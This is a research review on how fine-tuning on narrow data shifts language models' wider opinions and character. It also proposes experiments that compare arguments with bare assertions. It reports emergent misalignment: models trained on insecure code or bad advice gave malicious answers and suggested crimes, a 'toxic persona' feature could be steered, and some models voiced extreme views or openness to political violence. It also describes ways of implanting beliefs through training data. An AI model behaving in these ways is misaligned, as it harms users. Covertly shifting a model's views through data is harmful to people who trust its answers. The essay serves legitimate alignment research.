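None of this work compares an argument with a bare statement of its conclusion, and the standard method for making synthetic documents discourages arguing. Sutradhar and Roger had a model write documents that assume the claim is true. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) trained models on the idea that bears are the world's most beloved animal, and told its document writer to treat this as settled background, "never as a claim to argue for". That makes sense for implanting a belief, but it leaves out argument, which is the defining feature of persuasive writing.

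The comparison would need one conclusion and several sets of documents. Religion is a poor subject for that conclusion because developers train models to be neutral about it. A more mundane subject would work, such as whether public libraries should abolish fines for late books.

| Documents | A typical sentence |
|---|---|
| Argue for the conclusion | "Fines raise little money and keep the poorest readers away, so libraries should abolish them." |
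| Assert it | "Libraries should abolish fines, and the new staff manual explains how." |
| Mention it | "One speaker called for an end to fines, and the committee moved on to the roof." |
| Argue the opposite | "Fines bring books back for the next reader, so libraries should keep them." |
| Leave it out | "The committee discussed opening hours and moved on to the roof." |

The sets should match in length, format and number of training tokens, and the conclusion should appear equally often in the sets that argue for it, assert it and mention it. The tests would then cover all five distances:

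- **Same wording:** Complete the sentence "Fines raise little money and keep…"
- **Paraphrase:** Should someone pay for returning a novel a week late?
- **Same topic:** Should children need a parent's signature to borrow books?
- **Consequence:** Draft a budget for a town library, with its sources of income.
- **Unrelated domain:** Should a city cap rents?

The budget question matters because a model that has accepted the conclusion should leave fines out of the income without being reminded. The questions after the first should not contain any distinctive phrase from the documents, or the experimenter may measure only the effect of a cue, as may have happened with "long-horizon".

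An argument also contains reasons, which apply to other subjects. If library fines keep poor people away, then charging for missed bookings at a public pool may do the same. An experimenter could write two sets of arguments for abolishing library fines, one based on poverty and the other on the cost of collecting them, and train a separate model on each. Both sets reach the same conclusion, so any difference in the models' answers about the pool would have to come from the reasons. This would test whether a model has learned an argument more directly than anything in the studies so far.

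The documents that argue the opposite help prevent researchers from wrongly attributing a change to the particular view a model was trained on. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Owen Terry trained one version of a model to prefer coastal American sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both versions gave substantially different political answers from the original model, but they usually changed in similar ways. If Terry had trained only one version, it would have been easy to attribute the change to the teams it preferred.

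A further comparison would put the documents in the prompt instead of training on them. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026) gave five models, including Llama 3.1 8B, one-sided arguments about historical, political and religious questions. Agreement with the arguments' side mostly rose and never fell. It was consistently lower when the arguments were about a different question, even one from the same broad subject. These results give a baseline for how much an argument in the prompt changes an answer, and some evidence that the argument's content matters.

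The experimenter should score neutral answers as neutral and use a different model as judge from the one that wrote the documents, with human graders checking a sample. If answers are simply for or against and split about evenly, reliably detecting a five-point difference between two models takes around 1,600 questions at each distance, though fewer may be enough if both models answer the same questions. The experimenter should also train each version several times with different random seeds, as *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* did with three runs per animal.

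Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 for 40,000 documents, so six sets of that size would cost around $500. The repeated training runs would add to that.

Arguments might change answers to the direct questions less than assertions do, because arguing for a claim signals that people dispute it, but still have more effect on the swimming pool question. That would suggest the model had learned the reasons without fully accepting the conclusion. If bare mentions shifted the distant answers as much as arguments did, the persuasive content would have added nothing, and a writer could get the same effect by repeating the conclusion in committee minutes.

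## How narrow opinions lead a model to infer a whole character

If someone tells you they prefer country music to hip-hop, you might guess how they vote. Their taste in music doesn't imply their politics, but you know which opinions tend to go together. A language model can make the same guess from patterns in its training text, and fine-tuning it on one opinion can shift its own answers toward others that usually accompany it.

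According to the author-mixture account, training shifts the model towards the type of author who would write the training text, so the model also becomes more likely to express that type of author's other opinions.

### Insecure code and old bird names

In the best-known example, Betley and colleagues (2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This was the first demonstration of emergent misalignment.

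*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not arise when the code was secure, or when the training data presented the insecure code as educational. Handing over flawed code without mentioning the flaws suggests a careless or malicious author, but writing it for a lesson does not.

Betley and colleagues later trained a model to give the 19th-century names of birds. It then behaved in general as if it were from the 19th century, as Terry reports in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*. An old bird name is good evidence of when the writer lived, even though it implies nothing about other subjects.

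Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the original experiment to eight kinds of advice, including health, car maintenance and mathematics. Training GPT-4o on wrong advice in any one of these fields made it misbehave broadly, while training it on correct advice did not. One model trained on bad advice about cars suggested serious crimes to a user who needed money quickly.

Training on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misbehaviour than training on obviously wrong advice. The obviously wrong advice more often led to satirical answers, which the researchers did not count as misaligned. This fits the idea that the model infers what kind of person wrote the advice, since someone who says never to see a doctor is more likely to be joking than someone who gets a dosage slightly wrong.

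### Personas inside the network

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for these characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared the features before and after training on bad advice, then turned individual features up or down as the model wrote, a technique called steering.

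Of 2.1 million features, ten had the strongest control over misbehaviour. The most powerful was named the "toxic persona" feature because it responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

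Their explanation is that a model predicts bad advice better, and so lowers its training loss, by writing more like a malicious character. Training on bad advice therefore strengthens the malicious characters that the model learned in pretraining. Because these characters do much else besides give bad advice, the model becomes more likely to do those other things too.

Reinforcement learning had the same effect on a reasoning model, even though it gave the model only a score for each answer and no examples to copy. The researchers suggest that scores alone can cause broad misbehaviour because the model already has a representation of that behaviour. Some of these models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

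*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites work by Soligo and colleagues (2026) showing that a broad change in persona is easier for a model to learn than a narrow change, though a model could in principle learn to give bad advice about cars and stay the same otherwise. This finding agrees with Marks and colleagues' argument that a network tends to reuse the personas it already has.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). Training on subtly harmful advice made between 17% and 35% of answers misaligned, depending on the model and the subject. In Gemma 3 27B, steering a single feature that activates on attempts to make a chatbot act evil raised the rate to 62% without any harmful training. Only a fifth of the features the researchers considered promising had such an effect, but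 randomly chosen features almost never did.

Other evidence suggests that a single villainous character doesn't explain all these results. For each model, Li and colleagues found the direction in its activations that best separated misaligned answers from ordinary ones. The directions for models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 would mean identical). The directions for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised them to 15.3%.

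*An Emergent Mirage* also found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature. Several characters would fit these results better than one. But if every dataset has its own character, the persona account predicts little that you couldn't learn by testing the model.

### Earlier work on political text

Chen and colleagues (2024) showed that political opinions spread in a similar way. Their dataset, as described in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), has about 6,000 questions on crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. Fine-tuning a model on right-leaning answers about race also affects its answers about the economy.

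To find out why, Zhang and colleagues trained left-leaning and right-leaning versions of four small models on each of six topics, then looked for the neurons (individual units) whose activity differed most between the two versions. About 4% of neurons differed on all six topics. When the researchers copied the activity of these general neurons from a right-leaning model into the original model, its answers moved to the right on every topic. Copying the activity of neurons specific to one topic mostly affected answers on that topic.

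Freezing the general neurons during fine-tuning reduced the measure of spread to other topics in Llama 3.1 8B from an average of 0.63 to 0.42, while freezing random neurons did not reduce it. So the general neurons carry some of the effect, but most of it remained when they were frozen. The models were also prompted to write from a political perspective, and the grader could only label answers left or right, so the experiment can't show whether the models would have expressed these opinions without being asked.

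A change in political answers also doesn't have to mean that the model has taken on a character. Terry trained each of the two models on fewer than 100 examples that asked for a favourite sports team and answered with a name. Both models then sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, while the original model almost always gave 9. But when Terry asked them to explain such ratings, they often contradicted themselves or wrote something irrelevant, and one wrote that it should have answered 9. Terry suggests that they may only have learned to voice opinions, or become less coherent. If a model had inferred a character, its opinions should fit together and suit the training text.

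### Two hundred answers about economics

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat found a much more coherent pattern in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 questions and answers about economics, music, food safety or workplace policy.

For economics, the researchers had Claude answer 200 technical questions from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced point of view. Claude's right-leaning answer on the best tax base was to tax consumption, because taxes on capital discourage investment. Its left-leaning answer was to tax capital and wealth, because they are concentrated at the top. The answers were dry and academic, and the instructions ruled out parties, politicians and culture-war topics. Except for one deliberately false set on food safety, the researchers judged all the training answers factually defensible, and all of them passed OpenAI's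 moderation checks.

They call the result **ideological generalisation** and measure it in two ways. In both, another copy of GPT-4.1 gives each answer a lean score from 0 (right) to 1 (left).

- **Breadth** is the range of topics on which the model's lean changes. For each topic, the shift is the mean lean score after fine-tuning minus the mean before it.
- **Amplification** is how far that shift exceeds the one that prompting produces. For the comparison, they gave the original model five of the training examples in its prompt and told it to keep the same perspective and values on all topics.

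The table gives the shifts for some of the ten political and cultural topics they tested. Negative numbers are shifts to the right.

| Topic | Right-leaning economics, fine-tuned | Right-leaning economics, in the prompt | Left-leaning economics, fine-tuned | Left-leaning economics, in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.31 | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| Environment | −0.22 | −0.11 | +0.19 | +0.15 |
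| Health and medicine | −0.18 | +0.02 | +0.24 | +0.19 |
| History before 1900 | −0.22 | +0.01 | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Cultural taste | −0.11 | −0.04 | +0.21 | +0.15 |
| Average of all ten topics | −0.20 | −0.01 | +0.20 | +0.15 |

Fine-tuning moved the model on all ten topics in both directions. It also moved the model on everyday topics, including consumer preferences (−0.18 and +0.16) and food and drink (−0.11 and +0.14). The model barely moved (−0.02 and +0.05) on questions about hobbies, games and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing.

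Amplification was large only for the right-leaning answers, averaging about 0.19, compared with 0.04 for the left-leaning ones. GPT-4.1 already leans left, so a few left-leaning examples may be enough to bring out its other left-leaning views. Within economics, prompting with right-leaning examples produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did, but the effect of prompting didn't carry over to other subjects.

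The comparison is uneven, though, because the prompt had five examples, while the fine-tuned model trained on 200, four times each. Testing a prompt with all 200 would better show how much of the gap comes from changing the weights.

The shifts don't depend on using GPT-4.1 as the judge. Graham and colleagues rescored the answers with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and got nearly the same pattern. They also asked the original and trained models to choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option on 159 questions, which needs no judge. The original model chose the left-leaning option 70% of the time, the right-trained model 42% and the left-trained model 86%.

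Training sets closer to ordinary business use had similar effects. Answers to 62 practical questions about business and finance shifted the model about three-quarters as far as the academic answers did. Fifty answers on workplace policy, written in the style of a diversity and inclusion consultant, produced about 90% of the left-leaning shift.

### Extreme answers and the balanced control

Some of the fine-tuned models gave answers far more extreme than anything they had trained on. The right-trained economics model, for example, repeated discredited claims about race and intelligence, and the left-trained one showed some openness to political violence. Many of these answers were responses to leading questions, but a few were responses to a plain request for the model's opinion of a group.

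To measure this, Graham and colleagues wrote 85 questions designed to bring out extreme right-wing views and 85 designed to bring out extreme left-wing views. A judge scored each answer from 0 (no extreme content) to 1.

| Model | Right-wing questions | Left-wing questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 |
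| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Right-coded musical taste | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Left-coded musical taste | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| False food-safety advice | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The balanced economics model scored as high as the right-leaning one on the right-wing questions, and the right-leaning model scored slightly higher on the left-wing questions than on the right-wing ones. Much of the rise in the economics models' scores therefore can't come from ideology.

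The scoring rules suggest another cause. The judge gave the lowest scores to answers that argued against an extreme premise, while neutral answers and unexplained refusals scored around 0.5. Training on dry academic answers may have made GPT-4.1 less likely to object, which would raise its score even if it didn't endorse the premises.

A second run of the right-wing questions, with more answers to each, did show a difference between the models. Converted to the same scale, the scores were 0.14 for the original model, 0.29 for the balanced model and 0.40 for the right-leaning model. So right-leaning content probably does add something, but about half of the increase also appears with balanced content. The result for musical taste is clearer. The model trained on right-coded taste scored far higher than the one trained on left-coded taste on the right-wing questions, and lower on the left-wing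 ones.

The balanced model also helps check how broadly the opinions spread. It moved right on all ten topics, by 0.05 on average and by about 0.1 on criminal justice and the environment, apparently because even textbook economics reads as slightly right of GPT-4.1's starting point. Measured against the balanced model, the right-leaning answers account for a shift of about 0.15 and the left-leaning answers for about 0.25.

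### A second model, human text and diluted training

Graham and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 12B, a smaller open model, and found smaller shifts of −0.04 after training on right-leaning economics answers and +0.09 after training on left-leaning ones. They describe this as consistent with their GPT-4.1 results. But training on balanced answers shifted Gemma by −0.06, further right than the right-leaning answers did, so the replication supports only the leftward effect on this measure. The three models did fall in the expected order on the forced-choice questions.

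Claude wrote the main training sets, so the researchers also tested text written by people. They took 147 questions and answers from the websites of three right-leaning think tanks, including the Heritage Foundation, and 92 from two left-leaning ones, keeping the answers word for word. GPT-4.1's score fell by 0.07 after training on the right-leaning set and rose by 0.11 after training on the left-leaning set. The right-leaning set was about tax and economic policy, but training on it also lowered the model's score on the environment from 0.63 to 0.49.

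The share of answers to the extreme-views questions that scored 0.7 or more rose from 0.4% to 24.7% after training on the right-leaning set and to 5.1% after training on the left-leaning set. However, these texts are openly political, and the left-leaning set covers some of the same topics as the test questions. Each result also comes from a single training run.

Adding 200 ordinary assistant answers to the 200 on economics weakened the effect. The left-leaning shift halved to +0.10 but remained on all ten topics. The right-leaning shift almost disappeared, at −0.02, and was still detectable on only two. Graham and colleagues point out that the right-leaning data has to counteract the model's existing lean.

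Dilution matters when extrapolating from these experiments to pretraining. Mixing equal parts neutral text and economics text removed most of the rightward shift, and a single essay in a pretraining corpus is diluted billions of times.

### A character or a dial

Some details of these results suggest that training gave the models different characters, rather than only moving them left or right politically. The right-leaning economics model engaged with race science when a question presented it academically, but it resisted conspiracy theories. The model trained on false food advice accepted almost any claim framed as a challenge to the mainstream, whether it came from the left or the right.

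Graham and colleagues also trained a model on the opinions of a snobbish lover of classical music. The model moved right on personal relationships (−0.19) and slightly left on the environment (+0.08). A shift along a single left-right scale would have moved both the same way, but a professor of music could easily hold this combination of views.

Training on food safety produced a different kind of character. One training set contained accurate advice in the voice of a wellness magazine. On a scale from scientific to credulous, the model's answers moved by 0.48 out of 1 on health and 0.53 on architecture. But its answers about hobbies and games, which were not supposed to change, also moved by 0.27. The model may mostly have learned a tone, which is harder to interpret as a set of opinions.

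One result fits neither account. Graham and colleagues asked the economics models to choose between physical directions, such as turning left or right at a fork, or stirring clockwise or anticlockwise. The original model chose the "right" option 47% of the time, the right-trained model 54% and the left-trained model 42%. Conservatives have no known preference for physical directions, so these differences suggest a shallow association between words. Such associations could also account for part of the shift on other topics.

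### Is this persuasion?

The economics answers contain real arguments, some of which apply to other topics. If regulation usually costs more than it achieves, that is a reason to oppose some environmental rules. A model that accepted the economic arguments could reach a view on the environment by following the same reasoning.

The music experiment suggests that explanation is unnecessary. The right-coded answers are lines like "Country every time", with at most a sentence about storytelling and melody. They contain no reason to change one's mind about prisons or schools. Yet training on 100 of them moved GPT-4.1 to the right by an average of 0.22 across the ten topics, about as far as 200 carefully argued answers on economics did, with roughly a tenth of the training text.

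Graham and colleagues also gave the models a German voting quiz, which compares answers on 38 policies with the parties' positions. The original GPT-4.1 agreed most with the Greens, at 86%. After training on right-coded musical taste, the model agreed most with the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the German parliament, at 89%, up from 24%. The musical tastes are connected to the policy positions by their association with a political identity, not by any argument about country music. Judges from six companies recognised that association in the music answers without being told about it.

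So a model can take on an author's views without being persuaded by any of the author's reasons. A person persuaded by an essay on tax should change their mind about tax first, and about other subjects only where the essay's reasons also apply. The music model, however, reached different conclusions about criminal justice after training on text about songs. Such a change can look like persuasion because the model starts to defend conclusions it used to reject.

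The economics model may have learned from the arguments as well as from the identity. These experiments can't separate the two because right-leaning reasons always came from a right-leaning voice.

An experimenter could separate the effect of the author from that of the argument by using texts whose authors take positions unusual for people like them. For example, a trade unionist might argue for abolishing rent control because it leaves young workers with nowhere to live. If training on this text moved the model's views on policing to the left, the author's identity would have caused the change. If the model became more sceptical of price caps on medicine but its other views stayed the same, the argument would have caused it. Comparing these results with those from matching texts by an economist with conventional free-market views would show how much each contributes.

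### Assistant answers are not essays

Nearly all the training data in these experiments paired users' questions with an assistant's replies. This format shapes the assistant more directly than an essay on a website would.

Vetter and colleagues tested how much this difference matters for emergent misalignment. They searched a million web pages for the ones that most strongly activated the persona features they had found. The top results were mostly blogs and opinion posts on political or moral subjects, along with fan pages about fictional characters. For each of three models, they cleaned up 1,000 of these texts, paired each text with a matching user question and trained the model on the pairs.

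The share of misaligned answers never rose above 4.6%, and many answers became incoherent. The researchers then had GPT-4o mini write new questions and answers based on the same web pages. Training on these raised the misaligned share to 10.4% in Gemma 3 27B, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. With questions and answers based on random web pages, the share reached only 4.0%. The subject matter therefore contributed, but it had a clear effect only after a model had rewritten the pages as an assistant's answers.

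Vetter and colleagues leave open whether the format or the machine-written phrasing made the difference. The think-tank experiment suggests that human phrasing isn't always an obstacle, since its answers were copied word for word from text people had published. But those answers came from FAQ, primer and glossary pages, so they were already the kind of explanation an assistant might give. Political lean may also be easier to shift than willingness to cause harm, which developers train against.

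The web pages did have some effect inside the models. In a separate test on the raw pages, training increased the activity of the targeted feature in 21 of 23 cases. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona from pretraining to the assistant rather than create a new one.

If that is right, an essay could affect the assistant's opinions indirectly. A model learns during pretraining which opinions go together, and an atheist's essay in favour of rent caps slightly strengthens the association between atheism and support for rent caps. If a developer's fine-tuning later made the assistant sound more like an atheist, the assistant would also become slightly more likely to favour rent caps.

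## Telling a learned belief from learned wording or tone

A model trained on despondent replies will probably give more despondent answers to other questions, but that alone doesn't show whether it learned some phrases, a gloomy tone or the belief that made the speaker gloomy. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a psychological questionnaire to tell these apart.

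The predictions come from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck, whose model of the mind is the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy. According to Beck, a single belief about the self, such as "I am incapable", affects what a person notices, how they explain and react to events, and whether they try. If language models work similarly, training a model on one kind of response should also change its other kinds of response, in a direction that depends on the belief.

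### Three accounts of what spreads

Suppose a model trains on reactions to everyday mishaps, all written by someone who feels incapable. When the bus is late, for example, the writer thinks, "I can't even get to work on time." Wu and colleagues distinguish three accounts of what the model learns.

- **Association:** The model learns only the trained wording. Its answers to other kinds of question may change too, but in no consistent direction.
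- **Register:** The model learns a tone. All negative replies become more likely, whether the speaker feels incapable, unlovable or worthless.
- **Construct:** The model learns the particular belief. Replies that express incapability gain more than other negative replies, even on kinds of question that were not in the training data. (Psychologists use "construct" for an underlying trait that they infer from many responses.)

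The sports-team experiment from earlier sections fits the association account. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, the models became more supportive of both gun rights and abortion, whichever teams they were trained on.

### The training and the questionnaire

Wu and colleagues paired 173 everyday situations with questions about immediate reactions, such as "What went through your mind?" GPT-4o answered each question as someone who held each of six beliefs about themselves: that they were worthless, unlovable, incapable, worthy, lovable or capable. It also wrote a neutral reply. This produced about 343 short replies per belief. The researchers then trained a separate version of each of ten open models, ranging from 1.7 to 70 billion weights, on the replies for each belief.

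Wu and colleagues' questionnaire has 96 items, 12 for each of eight kinds of response. A clinical expert drafted it, then revised it with a psychiatrist and another researcher. The main analysis excludes immediate thoughts, the only kind the training replies covered. It also excludes feelings and reactions to contrary evidence, because some training questions came close to them. The remaining 60 items cover five untrained kinds of response: descriptions of oneself, rules for living, coping, attention and memory, and explanations of events.

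Here is an invented item in the same format. A colleague finishes in an hour a report that would have taken you all day. Why did that happen?

| Belief | Reply |
|---|---|
| Worthless | "Things go well for people who matter more than I do." |
| Unlovable | "People help my colleague, and nobody offers to help me." |
| Incapable | "I'm not up to this kind of work." |
| Worthy | "My time matters too, and I had other things to look after." |
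| Lovable | "My colleague had help, and the others would help me if I asked." |
| Capable | "I'm still learning the method, and I'll be quicker next time." |

The model doesn't write an answer. The researchers calculate how probable it finds each reply:

score(reply) = (1/n) × Σ log p(token | question and earlier tokens)

Here n is the number of tokens in the reply, so a short reply gains no advantage from its length. The reply with the highest score counts as the model's choice, even if the gap is small. For example, if "incapable" scores −2.1 and "worthless" scores −2.2, the choice is "incapable".

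The association account does not predict any particular reply from a model trained on the late-bus reactions. If the model learned a tone, the first three replies should gain about equally. If it learned the belief, "I'm not up to this kind of work" should gain most.

Nine clinicians matched the real replies to the six beliefs without seeing the answer key, and were right 79.5% of the time on average. They mistook a belief for its opposite in fewer than 1% of judgements, so nearly all their errors confused one subject with another, such as worth with ability. Even specialists therefore find the beliefs harder to tell apart than the tones.

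### How much was tone?

Before training, the models chose the reply for any one belief on an average of 10 of the 60 items, as you would expect with six replies to choose from. After training, Llama 3.1 8B chose the reply that matched its trained belief on an average of 24 items, a shift of 23 percentage points. Across the ten models, the average shift ranged from 14 to 24 points. Every model shifted towards the trained belief on all five untrained kinds of response, by 8 to 32 points.

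Tone explains part of the shift. About 46 of Llama's 60 choices matched the positive or negative tone of its training text. If Llama had learned only the tone, it would have spread those choices evenly over the three beliefs with that tone, about 15 each. The shift would then have been about 9 points, roughly two-fifths of the actual shift. Tone's share was similar in Qwen3-8B and slightly under half in Gemma 4 E4B.

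The subject of the replies explains part of the remaining effect. For example, training on "incapable" replies made "incapable" gain on the other negative replies, but it also made "capable" gain on the other positive ones. So the models had partly learned which subject the speaker dwells on. But if they had learned only a subject and a tone, the two gains should have been about equal, and the second was about half the first when averaged over all the beliefs and models.

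Overlap with the training text explains little of the shift. Wu and colleagues removed items whose situations resembled a training situation and items whose matching replies were closest to the training replies. With the remaining 39 of 60 items, the shift changed by at most 2.2 points in the six models they checked. In Llama 3.1 8B, similarity in meaning between the test replies and the training replies explained about 7% of the variation in the results.

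They also looked for a shared cause inside the network. They measured how training changed the model's activations on the 12 items about immediate thoughts, then added that change to the original model's activations as it scored the other items. In Llama 3.1 8B, this produced a shift of up to 13.9 points, about 60% of the effect of training. In the other two models, it produced about 30% and 40% of the effect.

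Wu and colleagues measured how likely each reply was after the prompt "Say something" and subtracted this from the reply's score on the item. Llama's shift fell to 6.1 points and was no longer specific to the trained belief, so most of the original shift came from replies that had become more likely whatever the question was. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that the belief is largely independent of the situation. A simpler possible explanation is that the model learned a general habit of saying it is incompetent. Tests where the model has no chance to talk about itself can better distinguish these explanations.

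### "I don't know"

In one such test, the models answered 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Without an "I don't know" option, the version trained to feel incapable and the version trained to feel capable got almost the same number right. Wu and colleagues then added the option and looked at the questions both versions had answered correctly. The incapable version gave "I don't know" between 2.7 and 5.6 times the probability the capable version did. In Qwen3-8B, the average probability was 20.3% for the incapable version and 3.6% for the capable one.

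The wording of the training replies can't easily explain this. The phrase "I don't know" appeared in 4 of the 343 "incapable" replies and 5 of the 343 "worthless" ones, yet training on "worthless" had a smaller effect on this test in every model.

Tone doesn't explain most of it either. In the three Llama runs and Qwen3-8B, the gap between the incapable and capable versions was 6.8 to 15.8 points over the whole test, while the gaps for the other two pairs of beliefs, about worth and being loved, were never more than 3.2. Tone played a larger part in Gemma 4 E4B, where the gap was 11.9 points for ability, 7.4 for worth and 6.2 for being loved.

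Wu and colleagues predicted before running the test that ability would matter most here, and that models trained on the belief that they are worthless would be less likely to state a need of their own. The second prediction also held in every set of models. But most of the 17 behavioural measures gave less specific results. Stated confidence and giving up on hard problems, for example, mostly changed with tone. The unlovable and lovable beliefs produced no clear pattern of behaviour. In one result that contradicted the theory, models with positive beliefs were more willing to accept an unfair division in a negotiation.

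Still, the result on factual questions is hard to explain as a habit of speech, because the models were trained on remarks about late buses and similar events, yet the training affected whether they gave answers they knew. A model that had inferred an unconfident character might do the same, so the result doesn't show that the belief works separately from a persona. The effect also differs from emergent misalignment, since only 2 of 4,800 free-form answers from the belief-trained models were misaligned.

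### Why a neutral control matters

Other research suggests that changing a model's tone can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content. Training five models on these replies raised their error rates by an average of 7.4 percentage points on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories. When the user expressed sadness, the increase was 11.9 points.

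As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. The cold-trained models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, which suggests that warmth caused the warm models' additional errors.

However, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, found similar damage without any change of tone. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a similar set of conversations with the original replies, and its TruthfulQA accuracy fell by 9 points, the same as after training on warm versions. A DeepSeek model lost 27 points on a mathematics test after training on the original replies and 23 after training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the declines to the mismatch between casual conversations and test questions.

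The two results don't fully contradict each other. Shi and colleagues used 15,870 conversations, about ten times as many as Ibrahim and colleagues, and mostly different models. Cold, concise replies may also have helped the models in the other experiment, which would make warmth look more harmful than it is. Measuring the effect of tone requires a neutral version of the training data.

Wu and colleagues had the same problem. Training on their neutral replies increased Llama's choice of "worthy" replies by 24 points, about as much as their main effect. They therefore compared each belief-trained model with the neutral-trained model as well as with the original. If they had trained only on "worthy" replies and compared the result with the original, they could have mistaken an effect of learning to talk like a person for a learned belief.

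### Whose words they are

An essay is normally somebody else's opinion, so it matters whether a model has to learn a belief in its own voice. Wu and colleagues tested this by training three models on the same sentences in four forms:

- the model's own reply in a conversation;
- the thoughts of someone called Sam;
- an entry in the model's own thought record, a kind of diary used in therapy;
- an example on a therapy worksheet.

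The model's answers about itself shifted most when the sentences were its own replies, less when they were Sam's thoughts, and least when they were worksheet examples. Even the worksheet examples still produced at least half the effect.

Format explains some of these differences. Like the conversation, the thought record is in the first person, but it produced a shift 6 to 8 points smaller. Moving a sentence out of the conversation apparently weakens its effect even when the speaker stays the same.

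This suggests that training on text by third parties can affect what a model says as itself, though less strongly than training on its own replies. An ordinary essay would probably have much less influence than the worksheets, which all expressed the same belief and were not contradicted by anything in the training data. When Vetter and colleagues trained models on raw web pages, the models' answers often looked like web pages, so a model trained on essays might likewise learn mainly to write essays.

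*Story Imprinting* (2026) gives further evidence that third-party text can change a model's choices. The researchers trained models on short stories about people who help each other. In some, a character gives good advice about spreadsheets but shows dislike for the task through body language, such as pausing over the keys. After training on these stories, Kimi K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over giving emotional support 16% of the time, compared with 43% after neutral stories and 66% after stories whose characters liked spreadsheets. The characters never stated a preference, so the model couldn't have copied such a statement.

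Another experiment in *Story Imprinting* comes closer to persuasive writing. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories in which one character argues that people should give priority to future generations, or else to people alive today, while another asks questions and sometimes objects. Details such as a Yale sweatshirt or a Wichita State cup showed where the advocate had studied. When the advocates for future generations had ties to elite universities and the advocates for people alive today did not, the model favoured future generations in 55% of its free-form answers. When the researchers swapped the universities, the figure was 21%.

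In both cases, the model had trained on arguments for both positions, so the difference came from who made them. The researchers suggest that models adopt more from characters who resemble the assistant, and that the assistant is in some way more like a graduate of an elite university. They also found that a helpful character had more influence than a dismissive one.

In a second test from the same experiment, the researchers asked the models to choose between charities. The original GPT-4.1 chose the future-focused charity 16% of the time. After training on stories with elite advocates for future generations, it chose that charity 72% of the time. In the control, where universities were assigned at random, the rate was still 69%, so almost all of the increase came from something in the training other than the advocates' elite status.

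Even training on these stories differs from training on web essays. In most of the experiments, the model learned each story as its own reply to a user who had asked for one. The researchers also trained a base model on stories as plain documents, but characters' habits carried over much less when the training data also included text like that used in pretraining.

### Adapting the test to an argument

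The questionnaire results concern beliefs about the self, which are very different from the conclusion of an argument. "I'm not up to this" is a reaction and gives no reasons to assess. A model has also seen much less text about whether it is capable than about whether God exists, so training on a few hundred replies may change the first belief more easily. Wu and colleagues did not test long conversations or how the models respond to contrary evidence, so their results cover only part of belief depth. The shift also fell to between 44% and 88% of its original size when they removed the instruction to speak as an ordinary person or told the model to be a helpful assistant.

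The method should still work for arguments. The library fines experiment proposed earlier compares arguments for and against one policy, which can't fully separate the conclusion from its tone or subject. It needs other policies that a writer could defend in the same tone. Abolishing fines, opening on Sundays and lending tools would be enough. For each policy, one set of essays would enthusiastically support the change and another would warn against it.

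1. Train a separate model on each of the six sets, and a seventh on neutral essays about libraries. Match the sets and repeat the training runs as in the earlier design.
2. Write questions of a kind that the essays don't answer, with one reply for each position. For "Why have visits fallen?", the replies might include "Fines scare people away", "It's shut when people are free" and "It has nothing but books".
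3. Have people who don't know the key match the replies to the positions.
4. Compare each model with the neutral one and with the original. Check how much likelier each reply has become after an unrelated prompt, and subtract that change.
5. Have the models write answers as well as score the prepared ones, under more than one system prompt.
6. Choose a practical task and predict in advance which essays will affect it most. For the library budget in the earlier design, that would be the essays on fines.

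The results for a model trained on essays against fines could then show what it had learned.

| Replies that gain on untrained questions | What the model probably learned |
|---|---|
| None, or different ones each time | The wording |
| All three replies in favour of change, about equally | An enthusiasm for change |
| Both replies about fines, for and against | A tendency to bring up fines |
| "Abolish fines", by more than tone and subject together would predict | The conclusion |

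The third row is meant to prevent mistaking shared vocabulary for a shared stance. The last row could still reflect a habit of repeating the conclusion, so the test also needs the budget.

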